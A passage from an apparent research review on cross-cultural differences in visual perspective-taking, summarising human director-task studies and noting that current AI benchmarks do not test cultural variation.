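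When Wu, Barr and colleagues (2013) examined the timing in *How culture influences perspective taking*, they found that the hidden block distracted both groups equally at first. The Chinese participants then suppressed the distraction sooner and more effectively, and the groups diverged 600 to 1,400 milliseconds after the distraction began. This suggests that people in both cultures start with an egocentric reading, and that culture affects how they correct it.

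A later study, *Perspective-taking across cultures* (Wang, Tseng and colleagues, 2019), found no clear difference between 31 Taiwanese and 31 British students tested in their own languages. When the director couldn't see every object, the Taiwanese students made egocentric errors in 5.2% of trials and the British students in 7.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Their eye movements were similar too. When either group followed a second director who could see everything, the first director's limited view seemed to distract them and slowed them slightly.

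This was not an exact replication, because it tested different populations and used different instructions. In the 2007 study, "the block" was ambiguous until the participant considered the director's view, which may have prompted people to consider it. In the later study, the hidden object was often the best match for the words, as with "the largest block". The 2019 paper also cites work in which people in Hong Kong made more egocentric errors after seeing Western symbols than after seeing Chinese ones. In both people and models, egocentrism depends heavily on the details of the test.

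There is little other evidence. *It's Not You, It's Me*, a review of individual differences, found only three studies that explicitly related culture to visual and spatial perspective-taking. One reported that Chinese adults were faster than Western adults at judging both what someone could see and what was on that person's left or right. The 2019 paper emphasises that both groups seemed to use the same methods, following the line of sight to judge what the person could see and imagining themselves in the person's position to judge left and right.

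None of the model tests in this section varies culture. FlipSet uses Arabic numerals and English letters, Guo and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, and the simulated homes in SpatialToM don't represent particular cultures. CulturalToM-VQA does ask perspective questions about photographs from many countries, but its published country comparison combines the results with those for other skills. We therefore don't know whether models take the perspective of people from some cultures better than others. We can't infer this from the human findings, because a model might do worse on unfamiliar faces, rooms or languages even if people everywhere take perspectives in the same way.

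A fair cross-cultural comparison should be easier to build for perspective-taking than for emotion or norms. A 6 looks like a 9 from across the table in every country, so the same answer key would work everywhere. The 2019 study provides a design, with matched instructions in Mandarin and English and directors of East Asian or Western appearance. Testers could give models both versions, then pair each language with the other director appearance to find out whether language or appearance affects the score.
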